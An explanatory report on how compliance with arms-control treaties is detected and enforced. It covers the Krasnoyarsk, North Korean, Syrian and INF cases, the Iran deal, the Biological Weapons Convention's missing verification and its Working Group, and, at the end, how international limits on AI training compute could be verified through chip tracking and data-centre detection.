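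Detection has improved. Baker finds no known major failures in the strongest verification systems for nuclear treaties, while the IAEA's earlier safeguards repeatedly missed undeclared sites. However, undiscovered violations would not appear in the record. The Soviet biological weapons programme, for example, stayed hidden for years under a treaty with no inspectors.

### Five breaches

| Breach | First evidence | Formal finding | How the dispute ended |
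|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar | 1983 | 1985 | Moscow admitted the violation in 1989 and dismantled the radar |
| North Korea's plutonium | 1992 | 1993 | North Korea froze production in 1994 and left the NPT in 2003 |
| Syria's retained chemical weapons | 2014 | 2017 | The government fell in 2024 |
| Russia's 9M729 missile | By 2013 | 2014 | The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019 |
| Russia's suspension of New START | 2022 | 2023 | The treaty expired in 2026 |

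In most of these cases, other governments or inspectors had good evidence of a violation within a few years. Getting the violator to stop was harder, and only the Krasnoyarsk dispute ended with the accused government fully correcting the breach.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward, because a large radar deep inside the country could help guide a nationwide missile defence, which the treaty banned. In 1983 American satellites found such a radar under construction in the Krasnoyarsk region of central Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and facing across Soviet territory. The Soviet Union said it was for tracking objects in space, and complained about American radars in Greenland and Britain.

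The Reagan administration formally called the radar a violation in 1985, and Washington later made its removal a condition for a new treaty on long-range weapons. The Soviet Union admitted the violation in October 1989. Dodge credits political change in Moscow rather than American pressure. The timing supports her, since the pressure achieved little before Gorbachev's reforms. But it also gave reformers a reason to give up the radar, because keeping it would have put a treaty they wanted at risk. Later Russian accounts say planners chose the site because building in the far north would have cost more. If so, the Soviet Union violated the treaty deliberately, but to save money rather than to prepare a secret missile defence.

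North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let the IAEA carry out full inspections until 1992. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. Within months, the inspectors' samples indicated that it had separated plutonium several times. The IAEA asked to visit two suspected waste sites, and in March 1993 North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. The agency reported North Korea to the UN Security Council the next month.

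The Clinton administration considered bombing North Korea's reactor but feared a war that could destroy much of Seoul. It threatened sanctions and negotiated instead. Roberts writes that Robert Gallucci, the chief American negotiator, credited sanctions with an important part in changing North Korea's mind. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium production under IAEA monitoring in return for fuel oil and a promise of two civilian reactors.

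The freeze lasted eight years. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, and the fuel shipments stopped. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, left the NPT in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. UN sanctions followed, but North Korea carried out five more tests by 2017. Inspectors had caught the false declaration quickly once they were allowed in. The response delayed the programme but could not end it, largely because North Korea could do so much damage to its neighbour.

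**Syria's retained chemical weapons.** Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and by June 2014 an international mission had shipped all of them out of the country during a civil war. Starting that year, OPCW experts found gaps and contradictions in the declaration. In April 2017, sarin killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun. That October, a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible and linked the sarin to ingredients from Syria's original stockpile.

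The United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base three days after the 2017 sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun. Russia used its Security Council veto to end the joint UN-OPCW investigation, and the OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. Syria still did not fully declare its chemical weapons, and no member requested a challenge inspection. The chance for a fuller inspection came when Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024 and the new authorities invited the OPCW in. The agency said in 2025 that it might have to examine more than 100 sites.

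The 2013–14 mission still removed 1,300 tonnes of chemicals that Assad's forces could have used in weapons. But it also shows why inspectors should not assume a state has no weapons left once everything it declared has been destroyed.

The 9M729 is a Russian cruise missile launched from a truck. The INF Treaty's ban on ground-launched missiles began at a range of 500 kilometres, but the treaty allowed longer test flights from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. In 2018 Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, explained that Russia had exploited this exception by testing the missile from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres, and then from a mobile launcher to less than 500. Each test could look legal by itself, but together they let Russia develop a truck-launched missile with a banned range.

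American officials raised the missile with Russia in 2013 and publicly declared a violation in 2014. They took two more years to call a meeting of the treaty's compliance commission, according to Dodge. By 2017 Russia had deployed the missile. Russia first denied that the missile existed, then said its range was only 480 kilometres. In January 2019 it displayed a launch canister, but a canister does not show how far the missile can fly.

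The United States withdrew in August 2019 and tested its own ground-launched missile 16 days later. In Iklé's terms this was a restorative response, because it freed the United States to match the weapon but left Russia no worse off than if there had been no treaty. The Trump administration also wanted to leave because the limits did not apply to China.

**New START.** Russia breached New START openly, so the breach was easy to detect. It had not attended the treaty's consultative commission since October 2021, and in August 2022 it refused to resume the inspections that both sides had paused during the pandemic. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that when President Putin suspended the treaty in February 2023, he gave Western support for Ukraine as his main reason.

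The United States withheld its own data and revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. These measures denied Russia what it had stopped providing, but they did not bring it back into compliance, since it evidently cared more about Ukraine than about inspecting American bases. Better verification would not have helped, because the treaty had become part of a larger conflict and the United States was not willing to change its policy on Ukraine to save the inspections.

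### Iran and the deal that inspectors said was working

An agreement can also collapse when the inspected state is complying. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group exposed secret nuclear facilities that the IAEA had missed. Years of sanctions and negotiations led to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action of 2015, an agreement between Iran and the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran agreed to keep no more than 300 kilograms of uranium, enriched to at most 3.67 per cent, and to accept much closer inspection. In return, the other parties lifted sanctions.

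The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to these limits, but President Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018 and brought back American sanctions. According to Wasil and colleagues, his administration objected that the deal was too weak, did not cover ballistic missiles and ignored Iran's role in regional conflicts. Some critics also thought Iran could still hide nuclear work from the inspectors. Only this last objection concerned verification, so better inspections would not have answered the others.

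Iran stayed within the limits for about another year, then began exceeding them. By June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites, it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade. Defenders of the deal see this as proof that the limits had been working. Opponents answer that several of the most important limits would have expired within 10 to 15 years anyway.

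Iklé asked what would happen to a state caught cheating. States also have to consider what they will get for complying. Iran lost much of its reward while it was keeping the agreement, and Iraq remained under sanctions after giving up its weapons. The Iran deal was especially easy for the United States to leave because it was a political commitment that the Senate had never approved. A government that remembers this case may demand more of its reward in advance, or keep the means to restart its programme.

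### Do democracies avoid calling out violations?

Critics of arms control argue that democratic governments are slow to accuse violators because leaders who negotiated a treaty and told voters it makes them safer do not want to announce that it has failed. Trachtenberg endorses an analysis that accuses Washington of "systemic delay" in calling out Russian violations. In the early 1980s Senator Malcolm Wallop, who had advised on the SALT negotiations, complained that arguments over technical details of Soviet cheating distracted from the state of America's own forces.

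Dodge's best example comes from the 1930s, when Germany announced that its battleship *Bismarck* displaced 35,000 tons. The true figure was 41,700. When doubts arose, Thomas Phillips, a senior British naval planner who had helped negotiate the naval agreement with Germany, replied that Britain's main safeguard was "the good faith of the signatories". The Admiralty rejected higher estimates from its own intelligence service, and began to understand its mistake only after it had sunk the ship in 1941 and questioned the survivors.

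This bias is real, but governments that dislike a treaty have the opposite bias. For example, the Reagan administration's charge that Soviet tests broke the 150-kiloton limit rested partly on a formula that overestimated their yields. The Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START* notes that American officials have more recently alleged that China conducted a secret nuclear test in 2020, and that President Trump has threatened to resume American testing. Krass, writing for SIPRI, observed that the assessment of a suspected violation cannot be separated from its political atmosphere, which applies both when governments make accusations and when they stay silent.

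There can also be good reasons to wait. In the 1980s Washington accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using a toxin weapon called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia. Scientists later found that many of the supposed samples were bee droppings full of pollen. Roberts writes that the episode made many allies doubt American evidence, so it became harder to build coalitions against later violators. He adds that some governments find it convenient to dispute the evidence, because accepting it would oblige them to act.

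Earlier accusations alone might not have changed much. The State Department repeated its finding about the 9M729 every year from 2014 to 2018, and Russia kept the missile. This supports another part of the critics' case, that Washington had not decided what to do once it had proved a violation.

Dodge also claims that democracies obey treaties while authoritarian states ignore them when they become inconvenient. The worst cases of secret cheating come from authoritarian governments, but the United States missed its deadline for destroying chemical weapons and left the Iran deal while Iran was complying. Chayes and Chayes doubt that democracies are more law-abiding and cite a 1972 ruling in which an American appeals court accepted that Congress can override a treaty.

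The critics' evidence also has a selection problem. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* studies Germany under the Versailles Treaty, the Krasnoyarsk radar, Iraq and North Korea. All four cases involve violations, so they can show how responses fail but not how often states cheat. Roberts counts more than 30 arms control measures that the United States joined between 1961 and 2001, and finds a good deal of compliance and some very serious cheating.

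Dodge's most practical proposal is for Congress to make each administration state, before a treaty takes effect, the likely violations and the consequences for each. She concedes that such a plan could not bind later governments. The Iran deal went further by including an automatic penalty, which let any remaining party restore UN sanctions without facing a veto in the Security Council. Britain, France and Germany used this power in 2025, and the sanctions returned that September. But Russia and China refused to recognise them, and Iran continued to keep inspectors away from its enriched uranium.

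## Why does the biological weapons ban have no inspectors, and what could be done instead?

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors because the governments that wrote it thought they could manage without them, and later governments could not agree on what inspectors should do. Britain's first draft, in 1969, would have let the UN investigate alleged attacks, but the Soviet Union opposed international inspection, and the final text left the idea out. The United States could accept a ban that nobody could check because President Nixon had already given up biological weapons on November 25, 1969, regardless of what other countries did. His advisers considered them unreliable, and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

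### A ban on purposes

Article I of the convention bans biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes, along with weapons and equipment designed to spread them. Specialists call this the general purpose criterion, and the convention uses it instead of a list of banned agents. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a daily account by the independent observer Richard Guthrie, describes the criterion as a rule that prohibits everything relevant unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose, in types and amounts that fit that purpose.

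The rule does not go out of date, because it covers undiscovered pathogens and ones that somebody might design with AI. But it makes compliance much harder to check. An SS-20 missile hidden in a forest broke the INF Treaty whatever its owners meant to do with it. A vial of anthrax bacteria is legal in a laboratory that is testing a vaccine and illegal in one that is preparing a weapon, so an inspector has to judge what the laboratory's scientists intend.

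Inspectors have to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether a site holds more material than its stated work needs, whether its scientists publish, who funds it, and whether its records match its equipment. Anything unusual may have an innocent explanation. Defensive research is the hardest case to judge, because scientists who test vaccines and protective masks have to work with the agents these are meant to protect against.

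Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, reports that some specialists increasingly think true verification may be impossible, since an observer cannot immediately tell legitimate research from a covert programme. A longer investigation can sometimes expose one, as it did in Iraq. UN inspectors noticed that the country had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could have used. They kept asking about it, and in July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents. But those inspectors had import records from supplier countries, years of access and a Security Council order. No government has offered to accept that much scrutiny.

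### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union helped to write the convention and then broke it. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise but did much of the weapons work. By some estimates, the whole programme employed about 60,000 people at dozens of sites at its peak. These numbers are uncertain and come largely from former insiders, but nobody now disputes that it was the largest biological weapons programme in history.

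The first public sign of a Soviet violation was an accident in April 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States publicly raised its suspicions in March 1980, during the convention's first review conference, but could not prove them. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson finally reached the city in 1992 and mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory. President Boris Yeltsin admitted that year that the military had caused the outbreak.

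Insiders revealed the wider programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992. They gave Western governments information that satellites could not, because the buildings had plausible civilian uses.

The convention allows members to consult each other about a problem (Article V) or complain to the UN Security Council (Article VI), where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States and Britain instead pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private, because they wanted his reforms and other treaties to succeed. American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991 and left convinced that the work was offensive. Soviet experts visited American sites that December. One of them, Alibek, later wrote that what he saw persuaded him the United States had no offensive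 programme.

In September 1992, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to make further visits to each other's non-military sites, and later to military ones. The arrangement broke down in the mid-1990s, and Russia never opened its military biological laboratories. The US State Department has said in recent annual reports that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

Members have taken only one complaint to the Security Council under Article VI. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of military biological work in Ukraine and proposed an investigation. Only Russia and China voted for the proposal, with three votes against and ten abstentions.

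### From VEREX to the rejected protocol

In September 1991 the convention's members asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, whether verification was scientifically and technically possible. The group met four times in 1992 and 1993 and studied 21 measures. Some, such as declarations, satellite images and the monitoring of publications, work from a distance, while others, such as interviews, sampling and equipment inspections, need a visit. The experts concluded that no single measure would be enough but that combinations could strengthen confidence in compliance.

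That finding did not mean that inspectors would catch a hidden programme, and governments could read it in different ways. In 1994 the members nevertheless set up a negotiating body, the Ad Hoc Group, which worked on a legally binding protocol from 1995. In March 2001 its chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, produced a complete draft of about 200 pages.

Under the draft, states would have declared their biodefence programmes, their highest-security laboratories, and certain vaccine plants and other sites. A new international organisation would have visited some declared sites at random, followed up unclear declarations and investigated suspected violations. On July 25, 2001, the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States could not support the draft and that no changes to it would help. At the review conference that December, the American delegation also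 tried to end the group's mandate. The conference adjourned for a year, and negotiations on a protocol have never resumed.

### Technical, commercial and political objections

The Bush administration's technical objection was that the protocol would not catch cheats. A government could leave a secret programme out of its declarations or run it within a legitimate institute, and a short visit would probably not settle what the institute was for. Supporters answered that regular declarations and visits would make a lie harder to maintain, and that investigators could go to undeclared sites. The two sides applied different standards. VEREX had asked whether checks would be better than none, while Washington asked whether it could rely on them to find a violation. The draft would probably have met only the first standard, at least for a small programme.

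Drug companies objected because visitors might learn their production secrets. The American industry was also wary because Russian teams had visited Pfizer plants in 1994 under the three-country agreement. Britain and several other countries held practice inspections at drug plants and laboratories, and reported that managed access could protect the owners' secrets. The draft went further and let the host decide how much to show during a random visit. That greatly reduced the risk to companies but also made the visits less informative.

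Governments also had military secrets to protect. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that American agencies had been running secret biodefence projects, which the government had not described in its annual declarations under the convention. Officials said the projects were defensive and legal. Inspectors would have had trouble confirming this without learning where American defences were weak, another example of the transparency–security trade-off.

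The political objections concerned trade and the value of treaties in general. Under Article X, members promise each other the "fullest possible exchange" of biological equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes. Iran and other importing countries argued that export controls violated this promise. Mahley objected that the protocol would weaken those controls. The Bush administration was also sceptical of new multilateral agreements, and it withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty the following year.

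Better instruments might have partly met the technical objection, and managed access might have partly met the commercial one, but neither would have ended the dispute over exports. The United States also took most of the public blame, so other governments with doubts about the draft did not have to explain them.

### Voluntary declarations

Without a protocol, members rely on annual declarations called confidence-building measures, which they agreed to exchange in 1986 and expanded in 1991. The declarations cover high-security laboratories, biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks, vaccine plants, relevant laws and past weapons programmes. Members have promised each other to submit them, but the convention does not require it.

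About 70 of just over 160 members submitted a declaration in 2010. In the early 2020s, around 100 did so each year, slightly more than half the membership. Some governments publish their declarations, while others share them only with fellow members. No international body checks whether the declarations are true. The Soviet Union took part from the first exchange in 1987 while still running its weapons programme, so taking part is weak evidence of compliance. Failing to submit a declaration is also weak evidence of a violation, because small health ministries often lack the staff to compile one.

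### The Working Group

In 2022 the members set up a Working Group to develop "specific and effective measures, including possible legally binding measures" (mandate quoted in Littlewood and Lentzos, 2024). This broke what the Italian ambassador Leonardo Bencini, president of that year's review conference, later called a 21-year deadlock. The group has seven topics: international cooperation, scientific developments, confidence-building and transparency, compliance and verification, national laws, help for a member that comes under attack, and organisation and finance. It also has to design two permanent bodies, one to review science and one to support cooperation.

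The group had 60 working days over four years. It decides by consensus, so any member can block a result. In late 2024 a plan to approve the two new bodies early, at a special conference, gained wide support. Russia stopped it with an interpretation of the group's mandate that the plan's supporters rejected, according to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025). The group then missed its target of finishing in 2025. UNODA's *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) lists the members' annual meeting that December as a three-day event, but it lasted one day because Russia blocked the agenda.

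When delegates met again in February 2026, they argued over what a future verification system should cover. The United States wanted to confine it to Articles I and II, which ban the weapons and require members to destroy any they have. Many delegations wanted a wider scope, and some hoped to include Article X, so that the system would also examine whether rich countries were sharing their technology. Members also disagreed over whether every verification measure had to be legally binding.

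The August session brought back many of these disputes, as CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes day by day:

- Exporting countries wanted to keep sovereign control over what they sell, while importing countries wanted a way to challenge refusals. Guthrie considers this probably the hardest issue of all.
- The United States questioned the phrase "legally-binding" in the passages on verification. India wanted any system to treat all members equally.
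- Russia wanted the text on annual declarations to take account of its proposal to cover military laboratories abroad.
- The United States objected to letting donors that are not member states, such as the European Union, pay into a cooperation fund. The Netherlands replied that it would probably not contribute on its own if the EU could not.
- Members disagreed over whether the new bodies would need consensus to act, and whether the annual meeting could take decisions between review conferences.

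Delegates even reopened passages they had settled in private. The chairman, Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, adjourned the first day early and told them to consider whether they wanted "to be serious". Small groups then made progress, and by Friday the members had agreed on the full declarations section and nearly all of the list of what future verification talks might cover. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) also reports measurable progress on the science body, but says transfer controls remained deeply contested.

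By the end of August delegates had accepted 93.5 per cent of the text, formally or informally. But every passage is provisional until the members adopt the whole report, and the remaining 6.5 per cent contains the questions on which they have disagreed for decades. Bencini warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Guthrie heard individual delegates wonder whether to move the work to the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons and has no article on trade for members to dispute.

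The tenth and last session opened in Geneva on December 7, 2026, with five days to finish. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged members to agree on the report that week (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI boosting biological weapons threat*). He pointed out that the convention has no permanent body to assess science, no dedicated mechanism for cooperation and no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). The report would go to the tenth review conference, due in 2027 on dates members have yet to set.

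Even if members adopted the entire draft, it would not create inspectors. It would have the 2027 conference set up another working group, open to all members, to study possible verification measures. The following review conference is due in 2032, so a binding system could hardly start before the mid-2030s unless members decide to act between conferences, which is one of the powers they are arguing about.

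### Trump's call for AI verification

On September 23, 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention "by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The announcement surprised nearly everyone who worked on the treaty, because the United States had resisted such efforts for more than two decades. Russia called the idea "brilliant". Fluegel advised diplomats to treat the speech as a rare and temporary political opportunity rather than dwell on the idea's technical weaknesses.

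The White House and the State Department published no plan, according to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a blog post by an observer with 29 years at the convention's meetings. At a lunchtime event in Geneva on December 15, 2025, Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested that AI could help governments fill in their annual declarations, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, detect and trace outbreaks, and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He also said that AI could "possibly support eventual verification measures", but his closing remarks on the need for effective verification did not mention AI. A representative of a non-governmental organisation asked how anyone would test such a system and keep people's trust in it, but the American speakers sidestepped the questions.

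American conduct in the negotiations has changed little since. Guthrie's reports on the February and August sessions describe American objections on scope, wording and donors, but no American proposal for an AI system. When the August session opened, only Iran had submitted a working paper. The administration has been more active at home, however. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* reports that it is reviving biosecurity work after earlier deep cuts, because of growing fears that AI could help attackers.

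Specialists see some uses for AI. Fluegel suggests using it to search public information for hints of secret programmes and to help officials with long treaty documents. Software could also translate declarations, compare them from year to year, and check them against scientific papers and company records. If a country declared no high-security laboratory but its scientists published work that required one, a program could find the mismatch in seconds. Help with the forms might also raise participation, since the work puts off some governments.

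None of this would reveal what a laboratory intends. Fluegel found some experts enthusiastic about AI and others strongly sceptical, but none who thought it could close the verification gap alone. The treaty's data are incomplete, because nearly half the members submit nothing and those with something to hide can leave it out.

Another problem is that weapons laboratories are rare, so most of the laboratories a program flagged would be innocent. Suppose that 10,000 laboratories leave enough public traces to analyse, and that two of them work on weapons. A program that recognises 90 per cent of weapons laboratories and wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent ones would flag about 102. On average, fewer than two of those would be guilty, and somebody would have to visit the other hundred to clear them. Developers could not measure these error rates reliably, because they know of only a handful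 of past weapons programmes, most of them decades old. Inspectors could use the flags to decide where to look first, but the convention has no inspectors.

Another idea is an international agreement to stop people from using AI to make biological weapons. NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit* suggested in September 2026 that the American and Chinese presidents could begin to lead on this danger. A few weeks earlier, Lewis (2026) had called proposals for such an agreement "disconnected from reality" in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*. The two presidents' joint declaration with Putin in November contained no arms control commitments, which so far supports Lewis's view.

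### Partial substitutes

Several other measures could do part of an inspector's work, and most of them do not need a new treaty.

| Measure | Whom it mainly constrains | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific review body | Nobody directly | Rules largely drafted, not yet set up |
| Investigation of alleged use | States and groups that carry out an attack | In place since the late 1980s, never used for a biological attack |
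| Attribution of outbreaks | Attackers who fear exposure | Possible in some cases, slow and open to dispute |
| Open-source monitoring | States with large or visible programmes | In regular use, with no formal role in the treaty |
| DNA synthesis screening | Individuals and small groups | Routine at many large suppliers, with uneven rules |

**Scientific review.** Members now discuss new science mainly at review conferences, held every five years. The draft report would create a large group open to experts from every member, a smaller committee of up to 25, and temporary groups for urgent subjects. The large group would report every year. Such a body could warn governments that a new technique had changed the risks or made some check easier, but it could not inspect laboratories. Its value depends on whether scientists can speak freely. Some delegations want its reports to be based on consensus,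 although many of them would accept a report that sets out the experts' disagreements.

Any UN member can ask the Secretary-General to investigate a suspected chemical or biological attack, and he can send a team without a Security Council vote. He last did so in 2013, when inspectors confirmed that someone had used sarin in Syria. Governments nominate the experts and laboratories he relies on, and investigators still need permission to enter a country. He can investigate only after an alleged attack, so he would have had no authority to inspect Soviet stockpiles under this arrangement.

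In October 2026 Russia, China, Iran and 15 other countries called for a review of the rules, according to *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The rules date from 1989 and 1990, and laboratory science has changed a great deal since then, so there is a case for updating them. But a review would also let governments add steps at which they could block an investigation, and the rules are valuable mainly because they have few such steps.

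If investigators could reliably trace an outbreak to its source, a government or group might expect to be punished for an attack. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats attribution as a form of deterrence for this reason. The record is mixed. Proving the source of the Sverdlovsk outbreak took 13 years and a change of regime. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001, the FBI spent years on the case and blamed a scientist at an army laboratory, who had died before any trial. A National Academies review later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. Governments still disagree about the origin of COVID-19. Attribution works best when genetic evidence, medical records and intelligence all agree, but the suspected country controls much of that evidence.

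In **open-source monitoring**, researchers and journalists study satellite images, scientific papers, patents, government contracts and job advertisements. In 2024 *The Washington Post* used satellite images to report a large expansion at Sergiev Posad, a Russian military site with a history of biological weapons work. The images could show new buildings with features typical of a high-security laboratory, but not whether the work inside was defensive, as Russia says. The method therefore puts most pressure on states that build on a large scale. It also finds far more in open societies, which makes honest countries look busier than secretive ones.

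Companies that make DNA to order can screen their orders by checking who the customer is and whether the requested sequence comes from a dangerous pathogen or toxin. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group with a large share of the market, have done this voluntarily since 2009. The US government issued screening guidance in 2010. In 2024 it announced that federally funded researchers would have to buy from suppliers that screen, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered a revision of that policy. IBBIS, a Geneva-based organisation that grew out of NTI's work, offers free screening software to companies that cannot afford their own.

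Screening DNA orders is the most practical substitute, because suppliers check an order before anyone has the material. Governments can require it under national law, and Article IV of the convention already obliges members to prevent biological weapons work on their territory. But its protection depends on the least careful supplier. Screening by companies with 80 per cent of the market does not stop 80 per cent of would-be attackers, because anyone they refuse can look for a supplier in the other 20 per cent. Lists of dangerous sequences also need constant revision as people use AI tools to design new ones. A state that can make its own DNA does not have to order it, so screening would not have stopped a programme like the Soviet one.

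## How could limits on AI development be verified?

Suppose the United States and China agree that developers must declare any training run above 10²⁵ operations before it starts and let the other side monitor it. The European Union's AI Act already puts extra safety duties on developers whose general-purpose models exceed this threshold. But Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that European regulators rely on the developers' own figures and have no independent way to check them. A rival government would want better evidence than self-reported figures.

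Inspectors could not verify limits on AI development just by visiting a data centre, because they need special tools to learn what a computer is doing, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide verification into three tasks for governments: accounting for new chips as factories make them, finding existing chips that nobody has declared, and checking how declared chips are used. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that a cheater will exploit whichever task inspectors do worst. If inspectors have a 95 per cent chance of noticing misuse of declared chips but a 30 per cent chance of finding a hidden data centre, a careful cheater will build a hidden data centre and face a 30 per cent chance of being caught.

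### How many chips, and for how long?

The threshold determines how large a hidden site would have to be. The usual unit of account is Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022. If Anyone Builds It's *Article II*, part of a draft treaty on the website of a book about AI risk, rates 16 of them at 15,840 trillion operations per second, or about 10¹⁵ each. If 10,000 of these chips run at 40 per cent of full speed, they perform

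10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second

They would need about 290 days (2.5 × 10⁷ seconds) for a run of 10²⁶ operations, and about 29 days for one of 10²⁵. They would draw about 10 megawatts of electricity. The table gives the time for other combinations.

| H100 chips | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |
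| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international limits. Four of them would outlaw training runs above a compute threshold, which ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. A cheater would have to hide 100,000 chips for most of a year to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, but only 1,000 chips for a month to reach 10²⁴. Experts who disagree about whether limits are verifiable may therefore have different thresholds in mind.

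### Accounting for new chips

New chips are the easiest to track because few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a few dozen sites could record each chip and follow it to a declared data centre. A secret factory for advanced chips is not feasible today. If tracking failed, governments could stop production altogether as a last resort. Koopmanschap and Barten don't discuss the commercial cost of stopping production, which would make any government slow to do it.

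Chips are harder to track once they are on sale. They pass through server builders, a few large distributors and many small resellers (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026). Avellar and Grunewald's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* rates methods that the United States could introduce within about a year to enforce its own export controls. Checking shipping documents is cheap, but the paper rates its effectiveness as low because people can forge documents. It rates on-site inspection as highly effective but too expensive to use everywhere, and video inspection as somewhere in between.

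Another method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds must come from within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method highly too, although nobody yet uses it to enforce export controls. It provides little information about chips in a warehouse or on a ship, because they are switched off.

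In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with smuggling AI chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme included showing inspectors non-working replicas in place of servers that had already left. If that is true, reading serial numbers would not have exposed the fraud. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors also check that the equipment works.

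Under a treaty, China would have to accept the same tracking of chips made by Huawei and other Chinese firms, and each government would want to check the other's register. Koopmanschap and Barten do not cover this mutual checking.

### Finding chips that nobody has declared

Tracking new chips does not account for the millions already sold. Epoch AI, a research group, has used building permits, company documents and satellite images to locate large AI data centres. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the sites it has identified hold about 3 million chips, or 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but ownership does not show where the chips are.

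That leaves 4.5 million chips. Epoch AI attributes 1.1 million of them to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. That limit isn't very reassuring, since a million H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in three days.

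The 15 per cent figure understates what governments could find. Epoch AI looked only for large sites and used only public sources, while intelligence agencies can also intercept messages and recruit informants.

Large data centres are easier to detect than small ones. A building with 10,000 H100s needs cooling equipment that normally appears only on much larger buildings. At 1,000 chips, the cooling looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that searches satellite images for data centres. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed the four smaller ones. Small sites are also harder to identify from electricity records, because there are roughly 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts in the world but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, and many other businesses use power at a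 steady rate.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can mostly find sites of 10,000 chips or more if nobody is trying to hide them, but they cannot rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They acknowledge that the 10,000 figure comes from a single analysis of public data.

### Why detection fails first

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the operations needed for a given capability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years and 1.2 × 10²⁴ in four. On 1,000 H100 chips, training would take eight years if it started now, 320 days if it started in two years and 36 days if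 it started in four. Faster chips would shorten these times further.

Governments would have to lower the threshold every year to keep covering the same capability. As the threshold fell, they would have to look for smaller sites. Satellites can usually find the large ones, but the smaller ones would look like any other commercial building and employ fewer people who might reveal them.

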